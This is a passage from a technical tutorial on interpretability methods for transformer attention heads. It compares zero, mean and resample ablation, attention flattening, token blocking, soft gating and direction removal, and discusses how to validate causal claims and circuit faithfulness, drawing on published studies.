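The weights at each position still sum to one, because they do in every reference text, and the head still averages values from the current text.

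A head that always attends to the previous token has the same pattern in every text, so replacing its pattern with the average over many texts leaves it unchanged, while flattening would disable it. An induction head attends to a different position in each text, depending on where the repetition is, so averaging spreads out its attention and removes most of its selectivity. If flattening a head does a lot of damage and using its average pattern does very little, the model probably relies on the head's usual positional pattern. Comparing the two could show how much of the damage in GPT-2 XL came from previous-token heads.

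Sashida and colleagues report that Hassid and colleagues found in 2022 that using averaged attention weights did not substantially degrade performance. This is compatible with large performance drops from flattening, because an average pattern can preserve much of what a head does if its attention depends mainly on position.

The query averaging that Gema and colleagues used is a related intervention. With a fixed average query $\bar q$, the weights are

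$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le t}\!\left(\frac{\bar q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The pattern still depends on the keys of the current text, so the head can still attend more to names than to commas, for example, but it can't adapt its attention to the token at position $t$. This tests whether the head has to match the current token against earlier ones, which is a narrower question than whether it has to select tokens at all.

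### Blocking chosen tokens

To test whether a head matters because it reads certain tokens, a researcher can block only those tokens. Setting a token's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax gives it a weight of zero, and the softmax distributes its former weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Blocking the second token in the example above changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to about 0.86, 0, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03. Most of the freed weight goes to the first token, so the head moves closer to its resting state.

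That result is mild only because the head has somewhere harmless to attend. If the blocked token had 99.9% of the attention weight, the remaining 0.1% would grow a thousandfold, and the head would copy whatever tokens shared it.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) compared this kind of blocking with mean ablation of the same heads. Their models had to learn a rule from labelled examples. One task was to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". Another was to label fruit–animal pairs ("grape shark") as "Foo" and furniture–profession pairs ("couch soldier") as "Bar".

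To find induction heads, the researchers repeated random sequences of tokens and measured how much each head attended from a token to the one that had followed it earlier. They mean-ablated the top 3% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over 500 samples of general text. In a separate run, they kept the heads but blocked their attention from each token to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For example, the last token before the answer is a colon, and labels had followed the earlier colons, so the heads could no longer read any label from the last colon's position.

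The table gives the accuracy of the intact model with ten examples in the prompt, and the change in percentage points.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads mean-ablated | Tokens blocked | Random heads mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | −39.8 | −32.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | −30.0 | −17.2 | −1.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | −15.6 | −26.9 | −4.0 |
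| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | −6.5 | −12.3 | +0.7 |

In Llama, blocking reproduced about four-fifths of the drop on letters and nearly three-fifths of the drop on word pairs. This supports the claim that the heads help mainly by attending to what followed similar tokens. On word pairs, they probably contribute something else as well, or can still get some of the same information from tokens that weren't blocked.

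In InternLM, blocking did more damage than mean ablation on both tasks. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their specific pattern. But a head that has only lost its useful tokens shouldn't do worse than one that supplies no information about the text. More likely, the blocked heads copied other tokens instead, and the later layers used these as if they were the right information. In Li and Janson's terms, blocking may have caused spoofing as well as deletion.

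Zeroing the blocked weights *after* the softmax would help test this. In the example, the weights would become 0.6, 0, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the head would lose only the blocked token's contribution. The drawback is that the weights would no longer sum to one, so part of any constant in the values would disappear. If the drop in InternLM became much smaller, the redirected attention probably caused the extra damage.

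### Forcing attention onto the wrong token

Redirecting a head's attention is useful when the researcher chooses where it goes. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend from "is" only to "window". If the model relies on the heads to identify the subject, it should start to prefer "dusty", which suits a window, over "amused", which suits a woman.

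They first computed $P$, the probability of "amused" when the only options are "amused" and "dusty". They then placed it on a scale between two reference sentences, "The woman is" and "The window is":

$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}} - P_{\text{window}}}$$

A value of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject as strongly as it would if the sentence didn't mention a window, and a value of 0 means it behaves as if the sentence were about the window.

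Over sentences of this kind, the intact model averaged 0.94. Forcing the four heads onto the wrong noun lowered this to 0.72. If the reference probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of "amused" would fall from about 85% to 68%, so the model would still clearly favour the true subject.

This is stronger evidence against the claim than a small drop under zero or mean ablation would be. When a signal is missing, later layers can use other sources, but here the heads send a signal that contradicts those sources, and the prediction still mostly follows the other sources. The intervention is also severe, since a head that normally puts part of its weight on the first token now puts all of it on "window". Information about the subject must also reach the prediction by other routes.

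It is uncertain whether these heads matter more than others. Timkey and Linzen repeated the experiment with sets of four random heads, resampling the sentences and head sets 100,000 times. On the measure based on word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of cases, above the researchers' 5% threshold. On a measure that covers the model's whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.46%. The experiment used only 48 sentences of one type and one small model, which is too little to answer the question. It also redirected attention only at the verb, so the heads may pass on information about the subject at other positions.

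### Freezing later heads' attention

*Pattern-preserving ablation* removes a head's output but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. This is the two-pass method from the discussion of later heads that attend to the wrong tokens: the second pass zeroes the head but reuses the attention weights from the first. A later head therefore outputs

$$o'_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha^{\text{intact}}_{t,j}\, W_V x'_j$$

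where $x'_j$ is the altered residual stream (after normalisation).

Olsson and colleagues point out that fixing the attention weights makes the ablation exact in a model without MLPs. Each head's output is then a linear function of the residual stream, so, leaving normalisation aside, the ablation subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that pass through the chosen head. This doesn't hold in a model with MLPs, because MLPs are nonlinear.

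The pair of heads that usually produces induction shows how this differs from ordinary zero ablation. An early head writes into each position which token came just before it. If "Dursley" follows "Mrs", the key at "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". At the next "Mrs", the induction head matches this key and attends to "Dursley". Zeroing the early head normally prevents the match, so the model can no longer complete the phrase. If the attention patterns are frozen when the early head is zeroed, the induction head still attends to "Dursley" and copies it, so the early head looks nearly useless.

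The gap between the two effects shows how much of the increase in loss depends on changes in later attention. Suppose ordinary zero ablation of the early head raises the loss by 2.0 nats and pattern-preserving ablation raises it by 0.2. The other 1.8 nats arise only when later heads can change where they attend. This difference may reflect a real contribution from the early head, as in the example, or the removal of a constant that later queries and keys depend on. Repeating both runs with the mean in place of zero would help distinguish these cases, because mean ablation preserves the constant. If most of the gap remains, the later heads probably depend on information from the early head that varies with the text.

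The agreement between the two methods in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* is limited evidence. The study reports it in one sentence without figures. It measured how well a model's word probabilities predict people's reading times, which may respond to an ablation differently from the loss. One of its five models has only one layer. The two methods are identical in that model, as they are for heads in the last layer of any model, because there are no later heads whose patterns could change.

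Researchers should therefore choose a method based on the claim they want to test. Ordinary ablation is better for testing whether the model needs a head for any purpose, because it includes the head's effect on later attention. Pattern-preserving ablation is suited to testing whether a head supplies content that later layers copy or add to the logits.

### Soft gates

Michel and colleagues used gates of either 1 or 0 on heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) use gates $g_h$ that can take any value between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.5 halves a head's output just before the output projection. They keep the model's weights fixed and fit all the gates together to maximize the probability the model gives the correct text.

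This alone can't separate a useful head from one that makes no difference. A useful head's gate ends up near 1, but the gate of a head that has no effect can stay anywhere, including near 1. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates again with a small extra term in the loss:

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to keep it bounded. A positive $\lambda$ pushes all the gates towards 1 and gives the values $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then start both of these fits from the result. A head's class depends on whether its gate moves in the direction $\lambda$ pushes it.

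| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

For instance, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.90$ has a facilitation score of 0.90. If $G^-$ were 0.05 instead, its irrelevance score would be about 0.90. (The paper also prints the irrelevance formula with the two gates exchanged, which doesn't fit its own definition.)

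The method fits only one number per head, which takes minutes, and needs no matched prompts. It also works on long answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As expected, closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, closing those of interfering heads raised it, and closing those of irrelevant heads barely changed it.

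On mathematics, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on commonsense questions. But these figures don't show how much the classes change between fits. The researchers repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows how many heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | In every fit | In at least one fit |
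|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Redundancy would produce this result. If heads A and B can each do the same job, pressure towards 0 can close either gate as long as the other stays open. One fit might then class A as facilitating and B as irrelevant, and the next might do the reverse. Nam and colleagues also conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each enough for a task. A class from a single fit therefore describes a head's role in one such set, and a claim about the head itself is justified only if the head keeps the same class across fits.

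Soft gates also inherit a weakness from zero ablation. Suppose a head always outputs 10 and the later part of the model subtracts 10. With a gate $g$ on the head, the squared error is

$$(10g - 10)^2 = 100\,(1 - g)^2$$

The gate has to stay near 1 in both fits, so the head counts as facilitating even though it carries no information about the text. Closing its gate afterwards confirms the class, because that check uses the same replacement. A researcher interested in information could instead place the gate between the head's mean output $\mu$ and its actual output $a$:

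$$a' = \mu + g\,(a - \mu)$$

At $g = 0$ this is mean ablation. The gate would then make no difference to the constant head, which would count as irrelevant.

### Removing one direction

The most selective of these interventions removes a single component of a head's output. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of interest, and $o$ the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The researcher subtracts the part of $o$ that lies along $u$:

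$$o' = o - (u \cdot o)\, u$$

For example, if $o = (2, 1, 3)$ and $u = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, then $u \cdot o = 3$ and $o' = (2, -0.8, 0.6)$. The new vector has no component along $u$, and the part of $o$ at right angles to $u$ is unchanged.

This sets the chosen component to zero, which can be as arbitrary as setting the whole output to zero. If the component averages 1 over the reference set, the researcher can set it to 1 instead by subtracting only the deviation from the mean:

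$$o' = o - \big(u \cdot (o - \mu)\big)\, u$$

In the example this gives $(2, -0.2, 1.4)$. The later layers still receive the constant part of the component and lose only the part that varies with the text.

The claim being tested determines which direction to remove. Suppose a researcher thinks a name mover head helps on the sentence about Mary and John by directly raising the logit of "Mary". The relevant direction is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", scaled to length 1. Apart from the final normalisation, the head's direct effect on the logit difference depends only on the component of its output along this direction. If removing that component does as much damage as ablating the whole head, the claim has good support. If it does much less, the head probably also acts through later layers that read other parts of its output.

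A small effect doesn't show that the information is unimportant. The head may write the same fact in several directions, and later layers can use whichever remain. Ahmad and colleagues studied directions chosen because they promote or suppress certain words. Such a direction can miss a form of the fact that only an MLP uses.

The reverse test keeps the component along $u$ and replaces everything else with its mean:

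$$o'' = \mu + \big(u \cdot (o - \mu)\big)\, u$$

If the model still does the task, the variation along that one direction is enough, at least while the other heads are intact. Both tests can create combinations that the head never outputs, as in the example of the disc. For example, a head might always write a name together with a signal of how certain the match is, and removing the name but keeping the signal could cause errors in a later layer that depends on receiving both.

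## Checking that a result supports a causal claim

Even a well-chosen intervention can mislead if the code changes the wrong numbers, if the score can't measure the damage, or if there is nothing to compare the damage with. Huang checked a zero-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small for these three problems, and each check changed the conclusion.

In the experiment, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, such as "chair river cloud apple. chair river cloud". It should continue with "apple". Huang made 200 of these sequences, used half to choose the five heads that mattered most, and kept the other half to test them.

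### Zeroing the wrong numbers

The original code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output, after the output projection had mixed the heads. To see what this removes, suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the projection turns them into $(a+b,\ a-b)$.

| Intervention | Block's output |
|---|---|
| None | $(4, 2)$ |
| Zero the first head before the projection | $(1, -1)$ |
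| Zero the first number after the projection | $(0, 2)$ |

The last version removes part of both heads' contributions and keeps part of both, so it isn't an ablation of either head.

In GPT-2 small, the effects of the 144 heads measured with the wrong method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured with the correct method, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The correlation is more informative, because the top-five lists from two unrelated rankings would also have no heads in common about 84% of the time. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

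The error is easy to miss because the wrong hook still lowers the score and gives a ranking. Huang's check on the hook catches it because the wrong hook changes the logits but not the numbers entering the projection.

### Scores that hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on the model's first choice, so it can stay the same even when an ablation makes the right word less likely. GPT-2 small continued 99.5% of the sequences correctly. The log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which reduced the typical probability to about 29%. A word with that probability can still be the model's first choice.

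Huang also tested sums such as "Q: 7+5=", on which the model scored 0%. Its accuracy couldn't fall any further, but the log-probability of the right answer still could, since it averaged −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700.

A change at this level is measurable but hard to interpret. If an ablation lowers the probability from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,000, the model can't have lost the ability to add, because it couldn't add before. It may only have become less likely to write a number. Tasks that the model usually but not always gets right avoid both problems.

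### Lucky choices and damage to other tasks

Choosing the five largest of 144 measured effects favours heads whose measurements happened to be too high. Suppose no head had any real effect and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five would still average about 0.11 nats on the prompts used to choose them, but about 0 on new prompts. Huang therefore measured the selected heads' effects again on the held-out half.

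The table compares these effects with those of random heads and of other heads from the same layers. It also shows *specificity*, the effect on copying minus the effect on sums. All figures are in nats.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity of the selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
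| Specificity of random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect as the selected set, and neither did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. This is strong evidence that the selected heads' effect isn't luck. (Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the results, so the figures don't show what removing all five together would do.)

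The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. In GPT-2 small, ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of random sets of heads had at least as large a specificity ($p = 0.078$). Huang then committed to reporting the result of a larger test, with 500 examples per task, and ran it once. Specificity fell to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). The evidence for specificity was stronger in DistilGPT2 ($p = 0.001$).

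These results don't show that the heads in GPT-2 small lack a special role in copying, especially since the model can't do the sums. But Huang is right not to claim that they are induction heads. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't use the output of an earlier head, which induction normally requires.

Low specificity is common even when the selected components matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* searched for circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more damage than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The conclusions also held under mean ablation, so zero ablation alone doesn't explain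 the low specificity. However, these circuits consist largely of MLPs, and single heads may be more specialised.

Ablating a head can also damage unrelated tasks because the head has several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Ablating it could harm all three kinds of processing even if it caused no over-penalisation.

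### What zero ablation leaves open

Huang didn't run mean or resample ablation and names this as a limitation. The held-out prompts and matched heads don't make up for it, because they protect against chance results, and over-penalisation is a systematic error. If later layers depend on a head's constant output, zeroing the head does the same damage on new prompts as on old ones. The ranking of heads was almost identical in the two halves ($\rho = 0.974$), but it would be just as stable if it mainly reflected the size of each head's average output.

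The random heads show that zeroing a typical head does little harm in this model. But the selected heads may have unusually large constants, so this comparison doesn't establish how much of their 0.412 nats comes from removing those constants.

Mean ablation would help answer this. The reference set could be sequences with the same format but seven different words, so that the average keeps the format but not the repetition. If the effect fell from 0.412 nats to near that of the random heads, most of the original effect probably came from the missing constant. If it stayed near 0.412, the later layers probably depend on information that varies with the words, as they seem to for the five mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Resample ablation would then test whether the average itself harms performance, although it would also bring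 in words from another sequence.

A researcher can also test whether a head moves the answer in a predicted direction, which general disruption is unlikely to do. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They looked for heads that passed two tests:

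- **Removal.** Zeroing the heads at the last token should make the shift disappear.
- **Recovery.** Giving the heads their average output from prompts with the other number of Bs should move the preference as far as changing the prompt does.

When all the Bs came first, a single head passed both the removal and recovery tests. Zeroing it removed 91% of the shift, and replacing its output gave a recovery score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Random heads from the same layer scored about 0.02 for removal and 0.05 for recovery.

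The first test is also less vulnerable to over-penalisation than simply measuring the drop in score. If zeroing a head changes the preference by the same amount at 50 and at 150 Bs, that change cancels when the researchers subtract one preference from the other. If zeroing makes the model less responsive to everything, the effect doesn't cancel, so the recovery test is useful.

The researchers had chosen eight heads using symbol prompts that asked for "yes" or "no". They then zeroed those heads while the model judged which of two claims more written reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points when they zeroed random sets of eight heads from the same layers. This supports the claim that the chosen heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them, though the 8.2-point drop was measured only with zeroing.

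### Published circuits under other ablations

The choice of ablation matters even more for a circuit, because the researcher replaces everything outside it. *Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the prompts with names, it is the percentage of the logit difference that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{circuit}}(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{model}}(x)]}$$

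where $d$ is the logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues retested this circuit and two others. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, the score rose to nearly 150%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores were also lower when they ablated at all token positions instead of only those that the circuit leaves out.

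The score also rose with the size of the reference set, and a set of about four prompts reproduced the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

The score also depends on whether you calculate the percentage before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. The formula above gives $100 \times 4/5 = 80\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On real prompts, some of these per-prompt percentages exceeded 10,000%. Very large values arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, but the middle half of the percentages also spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit with a good average score can therefore describe the model's behavior poorly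 on many individual prompts.

Another circuit, in a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. Its discoverers reported that it was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. They had resampled everything outside the circuit at all positions. When Miller and colleagues kept only the positions that the circuit specifies, its score fell sharply. Using mean ablation instead of resampling greatly improved the results for the version of the circuit that specifies connections.

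Their test of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B shows most clearly why two reasonable ablations can disagree. The circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing activations outside the circuit with resampled values gave 0% accuracy, far lower than replacing them with means. Ablating the entire model gave about 33% with means and 0% with resampling. The resampled values came from prompts about athletes in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, while means left it at chance among the three sports.

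The low score doesn't refute the original claim, which was only about where the model recalls the sport. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, both methods destroyed performance. This reverse test is a useful addition to any faithfulness score. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses the test, because mean ablation outside a circuit can give a good score for the wrong reasons.

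Later work has found the same sensitivity in other models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using values from matched prompts, then retested some with means. In the retest on the Python task, circuits in two models scored 0.00 and one in a third scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits seemed slightly better on the kind of input used to find them than on other inputs. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. A researcher who used only resampling could have mistaken the advantage for specialisation.

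### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a correct circuit by itself, because the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so we know exactly what it computes. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

One connection in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection removes the positions and breaks the program, while resampling replaces them with identical ones and changes nothing. So the connection belongs to the circuit if finding the positions is part of the task, but not if they are given. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When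 Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuit and to search for it, and ablated connections throughout, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

They apply the same reasoning to the prompts with names. They recommend zero ablation if the study should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between the names.

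A reader commenting on Miller and colleagues' forum post about the work objected that an average over general web text should work as well as zeros for a test meant to include the decision to output a name. The reply accepted the correction, so including that decision doesn't require the extra disruption that zeros can cause.

Another reader argued that every clearly stated question has a right ablation. In this reader's view, zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, while mean ablation only approximates resampling, which itself approximates the model's average behaviour over many replacements. The respondent agreed about zero ablation but defended mean ablation, because resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong output.

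Both sides have a point, and a calculation shows how they fit together. Let $f(x, a')$ be the model's prediction on prompt $x$ when the head outputs $a'$. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[a'])$, and resampling computes $f(x, a')$ for one draw. The average behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[f(x, a')\right]$$

In the soup example, scoring each resampled run separately gave an average loss of 1.204 nats. If we instead average the two possible probabilities, 90% and 10%, before scoring, we get 50% and the loss falls to 0.693 nats. In toy case B, where the later part of the model squares the head's output, averaging the predictions gives a loss of 0, while mean ablation gives a loss of 1.

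Averaging predictions before scoring them therefore avoids both the misleading information in a single draw and the unnatural values that averaging activations can produce. The resulting loss can't be higher than the average of the individual draws' losses, because the negative logarithm is convex. This method requires many forward passes per prompt but no fitting.

### Readable information and a harmful ablation

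Researchers often claim that a model uses a head to represent some information because a simple classifier can read the information from the head's output and ablating the head hurts performance on a task that needs the information. These two findings do not establish the claim, because the classifier may read one part of the output while the task depends on another.

Suppose a head outputs the pair $(10, s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for addition and $-1$ for subtraction. The later layers subtract 10 from the first number and ignore the second. A classifier can identify the operation perfectly from the head's output. Zeroing the head does great damage because it removes the 10, and restoring the output repairs the damage completely, but the model never uses $s$. Mean ablation or flipping the sign of $s$ would show this, since neither would have any effect.

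*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests causal claims about attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other type of question. A classifier could decode information about the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's output while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from ablating that head.

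The decisive test moved the head's output from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. If the output carried the operation, the model should have started to add. The log-probability of the other prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats when both prompts involved the same operation, so the head's output seems to carry something broader about the prompt it came from. None of the heads or sets of heads in the other tests transferred an operation cleanly either.

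This doesn't prove that the heads have no role in choosing the operation, because the second prompt still contains its own instruction, which other heads can read. The researchers also checked whether their method could detect a known task signal. The signal raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it couldn't override an explicit instruction. The negative results are therefore a good reason not to claim that a head carries a reusable operation, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't.

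### Choosing a test

The table matches common questions to interventions. Every test should use held-out prompts and a measure that can rise or fall. A small effect is ambiguous for every intervention in the table, because self-repair may have hidden the head's contribution.

| Question | Suitable intervention | Control needed | Sign of over-penalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model still work if someone deletes this head? | Zero ablation | Zero other heads from the same layer | None: any disruption is part of the answer |
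| Does the model need what the head passes on about this text? | Mean ablation over prompts where that information varies evenly, then optimal ablation if the effect is large | Ablate other heads from the same layer in the same way | A large effect under zeros that vanishes under the mean, or one under the mean that vanishes under the best constant |
| Does the head carry one particular fact? | Insert its output from a prompt that differs only in that fact | Insert its output from a prompt with the same fact and different wording | The control does as much damage, or the answer becomes nonsense instead of changing to match the new fact |
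| Does the head signal which task the prompt sets? | Mean ablation over many tasks | Mean ablation over the task's own prompts, which should do little harm | Only zeros hurt performance |
| Does the head have to select particular tokens? | Attention flattening that keeps the first token's weight | Flatten random heads on texts of the same length | Flattening does more damage than mean ablation |
| Is the head specific to one task? | The same ablation on several tasks that the model can do | Compare with the specificity of random heads | All tasks suffer under zeros but not under a mean over general text |
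| Is a circuit enough for the task? | Means or matched outputs everywhere outside it | Test random circuits of the same size, and ablate the circuit itself | Faithfulness rises sharply with optimal constants, while random circuits still fail |
| Does the head carry an operation that works in other prompts? | Move its output into a prompt that asks for a different operation | Move its output between prompts that ask for the same operation | Zeroing the head does damage, but reversing the operation in its output changes nothing |
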